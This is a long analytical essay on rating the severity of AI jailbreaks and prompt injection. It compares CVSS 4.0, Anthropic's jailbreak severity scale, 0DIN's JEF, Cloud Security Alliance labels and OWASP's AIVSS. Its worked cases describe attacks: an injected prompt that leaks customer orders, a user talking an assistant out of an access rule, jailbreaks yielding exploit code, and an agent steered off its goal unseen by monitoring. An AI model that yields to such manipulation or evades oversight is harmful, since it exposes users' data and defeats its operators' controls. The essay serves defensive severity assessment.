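Setting Modified Vulnerable System Integrity to Low (MVI:L) raises the score for a jailbreak that produces a rude poem from 0.0 to 6.9, the top of the Medium range. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions rises to the same score, unless the deployer thinks it meets FIRST's test for High integrity impact. In that case it scores 8.7, only 1.8 points more than the poem.

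Accepting the integrity argument would also create too many findings. A jailbreak of a popular model may work in thousands of products, and every deployer who accepts the argument would have to track a Medium finding that only the model's developer can fix properly. The finding would hardly matter to most of those deployers, since a person who wants the weapon instructions can get them from any of the other products.

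### Jailbreaks that unlock a tool

CVSS works much better when the manipulated model can take actions. Barlow gives the example of a customer service chatbot with a tool for looking up orders. An injected prompt makes the chatbot call the tool without proper authorisation and return another customer's order details. This loss of confidentiality scores 6.9 if the impact is Low, using the document assistant's values for how the attack works. If the attacker can retrieve any customer's order, and the details are sensitive enough for a High impact, it scores 8.7.

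A jailbreak can have the same effect when the model's refusal is the only access control on a tool. Suppose the hospital relies on a sentence in the assistant's system prompt to stop anyone but doctors from changing medication orders. A receptionist who talks the assistant out of the rule and changes a dose has altered data without authorisation. With MVI:H and MPR:L, the finding scores 7.1, or 9.2 if the hospital also has grounds for MSI:S. The same jailbreak scores 0.0 when a doctor uses it, because the doctor was already allowed to change the order.

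The hospital can stop the receptionist by making the ordering system check who is asking. The jailbreak might still work afterwards, but it would produce only text.

Malicious code is harder to score. If the assistant runs the code on the office's own servers, the office can score the damage. But if the user copies the code and attacks another company with it, the assistant's owner has lost nothing, and the flaw in the other company's software has its own score. No CVSS score then includes the model's contribution to the attack.

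### Intigriti's separate tables for content harm

Intigriti, the bug bounty platform that employs Barlow, now rates the two kinds of finding separately. It uses CVSS for what Barlow calls AI security, where an attacker reaches data or misuses a tool. For harmful, misleading or biased output, it agrees on a severity table with each customer. The table ranks outcomes by type of harm, audience, real-world exposure and the worst case the customer fears.

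Barlow's main example is hateful language, which does far more damage to a brand if a model produces it while marketing a children's book than if it appears on an internal page that only colleagues read. Both cases score 0.0 under strict CVSS, and both get the same score above zero under the integrity argument. A table written by the publisher can put them at opposite ends of its scale.

The example also explains why Barlow thinks the environmental metrics are not enough. They let a customer adjust a score, but only by reassessing a flaw's effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Barlow's comparison of a bank and an entertainment app with the same vulnerability and the same CVSS score is less convincing. If the vulnerability is technical, the bank can set its security requirements to High and the app can set its own to Low, so their scores may well differ. The objection holds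 only for harm that CVSS doesn't measure.

The tables also change what researchers are paid for. Barlow wants programmes to reward the severity, repeatability and exposure of the outcome rather than the cleverness of the bypass. A crude jailbreak should therefore earn more than an ingenious one if the customer considers its output more harmful.

Intigriti has a commercial interest in these tables because it sells the service of drawing them up, and Barlow's article ends by inviting readers to book a call. The article gives examples but no data on whether such tables lead to better decisions. Its central point about CVSS, however, follows from FIRST's definitions, so it doesn't depend on Intigriti's credibility.

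The drawback of this approach is that a rating has meaning only within the programme that issued it. One customer could rate an output Low and another could rate the same output Critical, and both would be right by their own tables. The customer also pays the bounties, so it has a reason to be careful about what it rates Critical. And a government can't use one publisher's table to judge whether a new jailbreak makes a model dangerous to everybody.

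### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time, according to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

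Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its tests, several less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. It called the reported behaviour a borderline case of routine defensive work. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, a figure Resilient Cyber says was verified by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

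The government later lifted the controls. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way of rating jailbreaks.

CVSS would not have helped either side. As described, the bypass did not expose Anthropic's data or alter its systems, so on a strict reading the jailbreak scores 0.0, even though it took a leading model off the market for more than two weeks.

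### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of the scale within days of the announcement. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gets a high score | What gets a low score |
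|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at an expert's level, or a big saving of time for experts | Nothing beyond the tools attackers already have |
| Breadth | One technique works for many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

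Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter all day but produces something that would impress a professional hacker scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs hacking skill to pick out the attempts that work.

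The scorer adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level, with two exceptions. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or public the technique is. Scorers may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if they think it is too low for the danger, for example because a repair is unlikely soon or because the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

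Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples from both ends of Anthropic's CJS scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials as CJS-0.

Anthropic also gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when it became public in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial. The same finding today would provide zero gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the level drops to CJS-0.

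This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, but a jailbreak's level can go out of date whenever a competitor releases a better model, whereas FIRST describes the CVSS base metrics as constant over time. Anyone who publishes a level should date it, as with the Automatable label, and name the tools used as the baseline.

The rule about zero capability gain also settles the Fable 5 dispute in Anthropic's favour, provided Anthropic's tests were right. If weaker models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the finding is CJS-0 regardless of its other features. An official who distrusted those tests would still disagree with Anthropic, but only about whether weaker models could do the same, which can be measured. Measuring it requires access to the model, experts to judge its output and a fair choice of competing tools. The developer is in the best position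 to supply all three, but it also has the most to gain from a low result.

None of the four axes accounts for the product the model runs in. This matters less for jailbreaks that produce attack code, because the attacker uses the code elsewhere and the effect on the victim is the same whether it came from a bookshop's chatbot or a bank's. But the scale is no use to the bookshop, because hateful language gives a hacker no new capability and is therefore rated CJS-0 both in the children's book and on the internal page.

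### The Frontier Model Forum and 0DIN

In November 2026 a broader industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took up the idea and proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

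Those criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, which is unsurprising because Anthropic and its three named drafting partners are four of the Forum's six members. "Deploy" here means using the jailbreak. None of the three criteria covers where a customer has installed the model or what the model can reach from there.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla started, scores jailbreaks from the model's output alone. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), set out in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives a jailbreak tactic a severity score from 0 to 10. Separate modules check responses for particular kinds of prohibited content. Thal (2026) explains in *JEF Framework Expansion* that each module scores from 0 to 100 how much of that content the model has revealed, and that these scores feed into the overall one. Thal lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic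 manipulation and copyright violations among the categories.

The modules check for specific technical details and weight them, so a response that merely sounds forbidden scores low. In one module, a generic list of laboratory items cannot reach the 70 per cent that 0DIN requires to accept a submission for a bounty. This makes the results easier to repeat than a panel's opinion, but somebody has to write a module before the framework can score a new kind of harm. Thal describes a registry that lets outside contributors add modules.

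JEF and Anthropic's scale can give the same output opposite scores, because JEF measures how badly the safeguard failed and Anthropic's scale measures how much the failure helps an attacker. Suppose a model recites a complete drug recipe that has been in print for decades. JEF would score it highly because it is complete. If Anthropic's test of capability gain applied to drugs, the recipe would get zero because anyone can look it up.

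Neither approach accounts for differences between the organizations reading the score. A perfect score for copyright might matter a great deal to a publisher whose chatbot reproduces a rival's novel, but hardly at all to a company whose accounting assistant does the same for an employee.

### Deployment context and the lessons of CVSS

The table below applies three of the schemes to the cases above. Output with no use in hacking counts as CJS-0, and the publisher is assumed to care most about its reputation with parents.

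| Finding | CVSS 4.0, strict reading | Anthropic's scale | Publisher's own table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful language in marketing for a children's book | 0.0 | CJS-0 | Near the top |
| Hateful language on an internal page | 0.0 | CJS-0 | Near the bottom |
| Attack code that existing tools can match | 0.0 | CJS-0 | Low |
| Attack code beyond existing tools | 0.0 | CJS-1 or higher | Perhaps low |
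| One other customer's order details | 6.9 | CJS-0 | Not needed, since CVSS applies |

The fourth row is difficult to rate in customer tables because a publisher may reasonably care little that its chatbot can write novel attack code when the victims will be strangers. Someone other than the publisher has to rate that finding, which is the best argument for a scale that ignores deployment.

Resilient Cyber argues that such a scale won't be enough alone. It calls a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems "categorically different risk events", so the criteria need to account for what the model can access and do. CVSS can already cover part of this. If the jailbreak makes the model damage the production systems, the company can score the damage with CVSS and use the jailbreak's level to rate only the technique.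 But the two scores use different scales, and there is no published rule for combining them.

The history of CVSS suggests that most companies won't try. CVSS has had environmental metrics for years, but organisations have mostly used the vendor's base score, and Resilient Cyber expects them to treat a jailbreak's published level the same way. The US government also long set repair deadlines by CVSS severity, until CISA replaced that policy with one built on SSVC. Resilient Cyber also cites research in which fixing flaws by CVSS severity alone did no better than picking them at random. That research concerns which flaws attackers go on to exploit, not how much harm those flaws do, but it is still a reason to be wary of turning CJS levels directly into deadlines.

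Security teams partly made up for the weakness of CVSS with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses data from companies that watch for attacks across many networks. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent because only the developer can see attempts on its own service, and nobody sees attempts on models that people run on their own machines. The closest substitute on Anthropic's scale is discoverability, which measures whether attackers could find a technique, not whether they are using it.

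Some ranking of jailbreaks will still be necessary because developers can't expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. One of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level, that a fix is unlikely soon, could therefore apply often.

Critics also worry about who runs the scale. Resilient Cyber compares AI companies owning the scheme to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer that an independent body take over. It favors OWASP, which is developing a more general scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project.

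Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI finds that developers listen to its reports but contest the severity, set the timetable for repairs alone and don't guarantee to act. A shared severity scale would not oblige developers to act, but it would let a tester ask which axis they dispute and on what evidence.

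## How scorers rate AI findings in practice and what they add to CVSS

Environmental metrics can fit a score to a deployment only if the customer fills them in, and customers rarely do.

### Who supplies the metrics

*CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), announced that each vulnerability's page would show CVSS 4.0 data. But NVD's analysts still assess only the base metrics, so a customer who wants a supplemental metric such as Automatable must get it elsewhere.

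FIRST's Consumer Implementation Guide calls environmental enrichment by itself "rare" and describes the use of threat and environmental metrics together as very mature. *CVSSv4 is coming*, which the security company Tenable published before version 4.0 came out, also says that organisations rarely add other metrics to a base score, though neither source gives a count.

FIRST recommends that organisations start with the environmental metrics for which data is easiest to find, such as Attack Vector and the security requirements. This is risky for an AI assistant, because a firewall doesn't stop email and a server's rating may not account for the mailboxes that the assistant reads. An organisation could fill in these metrics automatically and end up with a less accurate score than the vendor's.

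According to FIRST's guide, some software suppliers, such as curl, Canonical and Debian, don't supply CVSS vectors, and suppliers like these sometimes use the supplemental metric Provider Urgency instead. A customer who receives only that label learns how urgent the supplier thinks the flaw is, but gets no metric values to adjust.

### Which AI findings reach the public record

NVD doesn't score vectors in which every impact is None, citing the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Under that definition, a flaw with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability shouldn't have a CVE record. Read strictly, this excludes a jailbreak that produces only a racist poem. Studies of AI severity that rely on CVE records will therefore mostly cover findings that someone has already accepted as having an impact on a system.

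Vague descriptions can raise scores because NVD assumes the worst case when a vendor withholds details. It gives a flaw with no details at all a 10.0. Microsoft's short description of EchoLeak, the 2025 email attack on its Copilot assistant, mentioned an unauthorised attacker, a network and the disclosure of information. NVD's vector closely matches those words, with a network attack, no privileges required and a loss of confidentiality only. NVD's score of 7.5 for EchoLeak may therefore reflect Microsoft's wording as much as the severity of the flaw.

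The published metric values for five Microsoft AI flaws illustrate how far practice lags behind CVSS 4.0. The five are EchoLeak, the later leak in Copilot's business chat, the GitHub Copilot flaw and two Copilot flaws from 2026. Databases and security firms list CVSS 3.1 values for all five, and CVSS 3.1 has no supplemental group. Four of the flaws also have Automatable labels, but these come from CISA's SSVC decisions. Spain's cybersecurity institute listed EchoLeak's CVSS 4.0 severity as awaiting analysis. Five flaws from a single vendor are a small sample, and other AI vendors may do better.

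### Language models as scorers

Microsoft and NVD disagreed on two of EchoLeak's eight base metrics, and their scores differed by 1.8 points. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) reports a larger test, in which language models scored 56 attacks on language models. There were eight attacks from each of seven types, including prompt injection, data poisoning and two kinds of jailbreak.

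GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI each scored every attack under four schemes: CVSS, SSVC, the OWASP Risk Rating and DREAD, an older method of rating threats. The researchers averaged the three answers for each factor, rounded the result and reviewed the models' reasoning themselves. They then measured how much the ratings varied from attack to attack, using entropy for CVSS. Entropy is zero if every attack gets the same value and highest if the attacks are spread evenly across the available values.

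The ratings varied little across the attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the factors are poorly suited to these attacks, especially those with fixed sets of values, as in CVSS. Schemes with more general factors distinguished better between the attacks.

Low variation is ambiguous evidence, however. Most attacks on a hosted model arrive over a network, so a scorer may be right to rate Attack Vector as Network nearly every time. The attacks also came largely from research papers. A technique in a paper isn't tied to a particular customer, set of documents or connected tools, so the scorer has nothing to enter in the environmental metrics, which are designed to separate two uses of the same technique.

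Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose two models rate an impact as None, one rates it as High, and the researchers code None, Low and High as 0, 1 and 2. The average is 0.67, which rounds to Low, a rating that none of the models gave. The study is therefore better evidence of how scores vary between attacks than of how closely scorers agree.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan did check the models against published ratings for nine conventional flaws, using CVSS 2.0 and 3.0.

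| | Complete vectors that matched | Individual values that matched |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 7 of 9 | 66 of 68 |
| SSVC | 1 of 9 | 27 of 36 |

The models' strong CVSS result may reflect memorized answers, because the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019 and their CVSS vectors had been public for years. A new prompt injection finding has no published vector, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would score one.

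Two wrong values out of 68 can still change a flaw's severity rating. For one flaw, the published vector lists the privileges required as high, while the models' vector lists them as none. In CVSS 3.0, that single change raises the score from 7.2 (High) to 9.8 (Critical). Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original ratings. That is plausible where an old exploit has fallen out of use, but the privileges an attacker needs don't change as a flaw ages.

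A more useful test of CVSS 4.0 would have several people separately score the same finding from the same deployment description. The staff assistant would be a good case. If an employee must ask for a summary, User Interaction and the system boundary each have two defensible readings, and the four combinations produce scores of 8.7, 7.7, 7.1 and 6.3. The test could show which readings scorers choose.

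### Five extra labels

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft manual for AI vulnerabilities adds five labels to CVSS: reproducibility, authorisation footprint, persistence, delegation depth and oversight bypass. Each is close to an existing metric but could also cover something CVSS does not.

| Label | Closest CVSS metrics | Gap it could fill |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Attack Complexity, Attack Requirements | How often an attack works over repeated attempts |
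| Authorisation footprint | The six impact metrics | Differences between agents whose impacts are all High |
| Persistence | Recovery | A planted instruction that survives while the service runs normally |
| Delegation depth | Subsequent system impacts | How many other agents pass the attack along |
| Oversight bypass | User Interaction, Attack Complexity | Whether the attack avoids human approval or monitoring |

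Reproducibility is probably the most useful label to add for prompt injection. Depending on the scorer, an instruction that works one time in ten can get the same Attack Requirements value, AT:P or AT:N, as one that works nine times in ten. A label that recorded the number of successes and attempts would remove the need to guess. It would also have to name the model version, because an update can change the success rate.

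Authorisation footprint would help a company whose CVSS score stays the same after it revokes nine of an agent's ten write permissions. Delegation depth is harder to justify. An attack that passes through four agents before reaching the payroll isn't necessarily worse than one that reaches it directly, and the extra steps may give defenders more chances to stop it. Delegation depth seems more useful for planning a repair than for ranking findings.

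A label that isn't used to calculate the score can repeat information in the vector without distorting the result. For example, an oversight bypass label might record that an attack avoids the approval prompt when the vector already has UI:N. The Alliance's numbering authority will at first cover only the Alliance's own tools, so most AI advisories will include the labels only if other vendors decide to use them.

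### How AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score

The Frontier Model Forum's rating system for jailbreaks, which Ferreira reported, is separate from CVSS. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) instead starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the AI agent can do. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

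In OWASP's view, an agent's abilities multiply the damage from an ordinary flaw. Its example is a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which it considers dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The scorer rates ten factors, such as autonomy, tools and memory, as 0.0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1.0 (full). Their sum, F, runs from 0 to 10. The formula is:

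`AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M`

T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. M, the mitigation factor, is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. T defaults to 0.97 and M to 1.00.

In one OWASP example, an attacker steers an online assistant away from its goal over a long conversation. The assistant starts giving inaccurate results, and the monitoring doesn't detect the problem. OWASP gives the flaw a CVSS score of 2.1 (Low) and the agent a factor sum of 6.5.

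| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Room above the CVSS score | 10 − 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Share of it that the agent adds | 6.5 ÷ 10 × 0.97 | 0.6305 |
| Uplift | 7.9 × 0.6305 | 4.98 |
| Score before mitigation | 2.1 + 4.98 | 7.08 |
| Final score, no effective mitigation | 7.08 × 1.00 | 7.1 (High) |

OWASP gives practical advice that a CVSS score alone doesn't provide. When the uplift is larger than the CVSS score, as it is here, OWASP advises restricting the agent before working on the technical flaw. For example, the owner could shorten the assistant's memory or add human supervision.

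The score of 2.1, however, comes from a mistake. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker must hold a conversation with the assistant, but FIRST's metric counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. With User Interaction set to None, the flaw scores 6.3 (Medium) in CVSS and 8.6 (High) in AIVSS, a much less surprising increase.

In another OWASP example, an inconsistency changes the final rating. An injected message passes through a customer service agent and crashes the agents behind it. OWASP explains that the customer service agent isn't compromised, but the vector gives it a High loss of availability (VA:H). Replacing VA:H with VA:N lowers the CVSS score from 7.1 to 5.3 and the AIVSS score from 9.4 (Critical) to 8.9 (High). Ordinary scorers will probably make such mistakes too, since the designers of a scheme for AI agents made them in its worked examples.

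### The narrow range of AIVSS scores

Before mitigation, an AIVSS score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. The 10 gets more weight when the agent is more capable, so the severity of the flaw affects the score less. The table uses the default multipliers.

| Factor sum | CVSS 0.0 | CVSS 5.0 | CVSS 8.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 7.5 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
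| 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

At a factor sum of 7.5, every unmitigated finding is at least High. The first column is odd because OWASP's published steps make no exception for a CVSS score of 0.0. A rude poem from an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 would score 7.3, even though the poem doesn't involve the agent's tools or memory. Scorers should stop when the CVSS score is zero, much as Anthropic's jailbreak scale stops when the capability gain is zero.

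The AIVSS scores for OWASP's ten examples cluster near the top of the scale, from 7.1 to 10.0, while their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4.

| Rating | Examples under CVSS | Examples under AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

AIVSS hardly changes the order of the ten findings OWASP uses as examples, although OWASP says it can significantly reshuffle the order of findings. The only two that swap places are the crashing agents and a deepfake used to extort a chief executive, and their CVSS scores were 0.3 apart. A security team that used AIVSS for these findings would have seven Critical ones to fix first, instead of three under CVSS.

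Under the formula, restricting an agent also lowers the score very little when the flaw is severe. Lowering one factor by half a point takes 0.38 off the score of a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, but only 0.06 off one with 8.7. If the office cut its assistant's long-term memory back to single sessions, that would be a real improvement, but the rounded score might not change.

OWASP also argues that patching a flaw without restricting the agent won't materially reduce the AIVSS risk. This is true in the formula if the patch only lowers the CVSS score, but a patch that removes the flaw leaves no finding to score.

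### Arithmetic on ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical.

The warning is about what users do with the result, but the same objection applies to the formula. It subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and treats the gap as a measured quantity, although CVSS 4.0 scores come from experts' rankings and a clustering algorithm. It also adds the factors together, which assumes that a partial ability counts exactly half as much as a full one, and that permission to control a power station counts as much as an instruction written in ordinary English.

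A small disagreement can move a finding from one rating to another. OWASP considers differences that cross a rating boundary meaningful, such as 6.8 and 7.2, but those scores are calculated the same way as 9.4 and 9.7. In the example of the steered assistant, OWASP scores self-modification at 1.0 because the assistant changes its own goal. Under OWASP's rubric, however, 1.0 is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and 0.5 is for agents that can change only their own prompts or settings. With 0.5, the finding's score falls from 7.1 to 6.7 and its rating from High to Medium.

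OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC for AI agents. In SSVC, the scorer follows a decision tree instead of adding up points, which avoids treating ranks as quantities. OWASP intends its version to turn an AIVSS rating into a decision about what to repair.

### Facts that AIVSS counts twice

Most of the ten factors overlap with something CVSS can already record.

| Factor | What earns 1.0 | Related CVSS metric |
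|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems without human approval | User Interaction |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | All six impact metrics |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives the tools | None |
| Context | Wide-ranging signals drive its decisions | None |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guards | Attack Requirements |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Integrity, if people can deny an action |
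| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | Recovery, which doesn't affect the score |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers | Confidentiality and integrity impacts |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | Subsequent system impacts |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or run code it writes | Integrity of the vulnerable system |

OWASP increases the overlap by telling scorers to base subsequent system impacts on everything the agent can reach by using tools, delegating to other agents or communicating with them. A scorer who follows that instruction has already counted the tools and the other agents before rating those two factors.

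This double counting has little effect on the document assistant's score, which is already close to 10. If a scorer gives the office's assistant a factor sum of 4.0, its AIVSS score is 9.2. The hospital's assistant can also change orders, which raises the autonomy, tools and language factors by half a point each, for a sum of 5.5. If the hospital records the write access only through the factors, the score is 9.4. If it records the access only as MVI:H, the score is 9.6, and if it does both, the score is 9.7.

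The agent factors can raise lower CVSS scores by more. In another of OWASP's examples, false data makes an agent at a water treatment plant shut off a city's supply and start decontamination. OWASP's CVSS score is 6.9, and the agent factors raise it to 9.2. But if a major injury is predictable, the operator can set MSI:S, which raises the CVSS score to 9.2 without AIVSS. Applying the agent factors to that score as well would raise it to 9.8.

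CVSS and AIVSS treat unreliable behaviour in opposite ways. If an injection works only one time in ten, AT:P lowers the CVSS score because the attacker may fail. AIVSS raises the score for variable behaviour. Both adjustments make sense, because unpredictability hinders the attacker but also makes it harder for the defender to test a fix. Readers can't separate these two effects in a single score that includes both adjustments.

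Both schemes also account for exploit maturity, but it affects the CVSS score much more. If nobody has reported an exploit for the staff assistant, its CVSS score falls from 8.7 to 6.6. Its AIVSS score falls only from 9.2 to 9.0, because AIVSS applies its threat multiplier only to the uplift. OWASP has a good argument for treating a proof of concept almost like an attack, since an injection is usually plain text that anyone can copy. That argument is much weaker when no exploit is known.

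The mitigation factor causes the largest changes. Recording the office's filter as MAC:H lowers the CVSS score by half a point, while recording it as partial mitigation lowers the AIVSS score from 9.2 to 7.6. Doing both gives an AIVSS score of 7.4. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so no finding can score above 6.7, and even a flaw that lets a stranger change patients' prescriptions would be rated Medium. OWASP calls CVSS the "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor can lower the AIVSS score well below the CVSS score. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional and open to revision as organisations report their results.

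OWASP's instructions also conflict on untested filters. OWASP tells assessors to assume no mitigation by default unless they can demonstrate effective, validated controls, but it defines partial mitigation to include controls that nobody has validated against realistic attacks. Scorers should treat an untested filter as no mitigation, which agrees with FIRST's advice to validate controls before lowering a score.

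### Which CVSS score to start from

OWASP calls the input CVSS_Base but defines it as "the CVSS v4.0 score of the vulnerability", and its examples use base vectors. The choice between the base score and the customer's environmental score matters much more than the double counting. In the table, the public website's assistant has the same factor sum as the office's assistant, and the hospital's environmental score includes its Safety value.

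| Deployment | Factor sum | AIVSS from the vendor's 8.7 | Environmental score | AIVSS from the environmental score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public website | 4.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Office | 4.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Hospital | 5.5 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Starting from the base score, AIVSS rates a leak of public web pages Critical, because none of its ten factors covers whether the data is secret. So AIVSS can't replace the environmental metrics. A customer using it should start from the environmental score, stop if that score is zero, and leave out any factor that a modified base metric already covers. For the hospital, AIVSS then adds nothing to the score.

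OWASP rejects CVSS 3.1 scores as AIVSS inputs because versions 3.1 and 4.0 record impacts differently. Someone would first have to rescore EchoLeak in CVSS 4.0 and decide whether the stolen email was inside Copilot. The leak alone scores 8.7 if the email was inside and 7.7 if it was outside. With a factor sum of 4.0, AIVSS raises these scores to 9.2 (Critical) and 8.6 (High).

### What FIRST allows extensions to do

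FIRST's rules for extensions permit most of these additions. AIVSS does not change the existing metrics and formulas, and it keeps its own factors separate. Its scores stay between 0 and 10 because the uplift never exceeds the gap to 10 and the mitigation factor can only lower the result. FIRST lets an extension adjust either a base score or one that includes threat and environmental metrics, and its rules do not forbid counting a fact twice.

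The Alliance's five labels can satisfy the same rules if they stay in their own group. Its rule for User Interaction violates those rules because it sets the metric to None whenever normal use triggers the attack, which changes the meaning of an existing metric. FIRST tells anyone who wants a different definition to create a new metric under a new name. The Alliance could apply its rule to a new label, such as "ordinary use", and leave User Interaction as FIRST defines it.

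FIRST offers to list validated extensions on its website. An entry needs a name, a description and a link to an authoritative page, and may include a calculator or a machine-readable format.

An extension's separate vector string starts with its name and version, so the second string for the office's assistant might begin `AIVSS:0.8/AUTONOMY:0.5/TOOLS:0.0`. OWASP, however, reports a single number and treats the CVSS score and the factor sum as optional supporting evidence. The office's leak and the water plant's shutdown both score 9.2, although the leak comes from a severe flaw in a fairly limited agent and the shutdown from a Medium flaw in a powerful one. Without the second string, the owner can't tell whether to repair the flaw or restrict the agent first.
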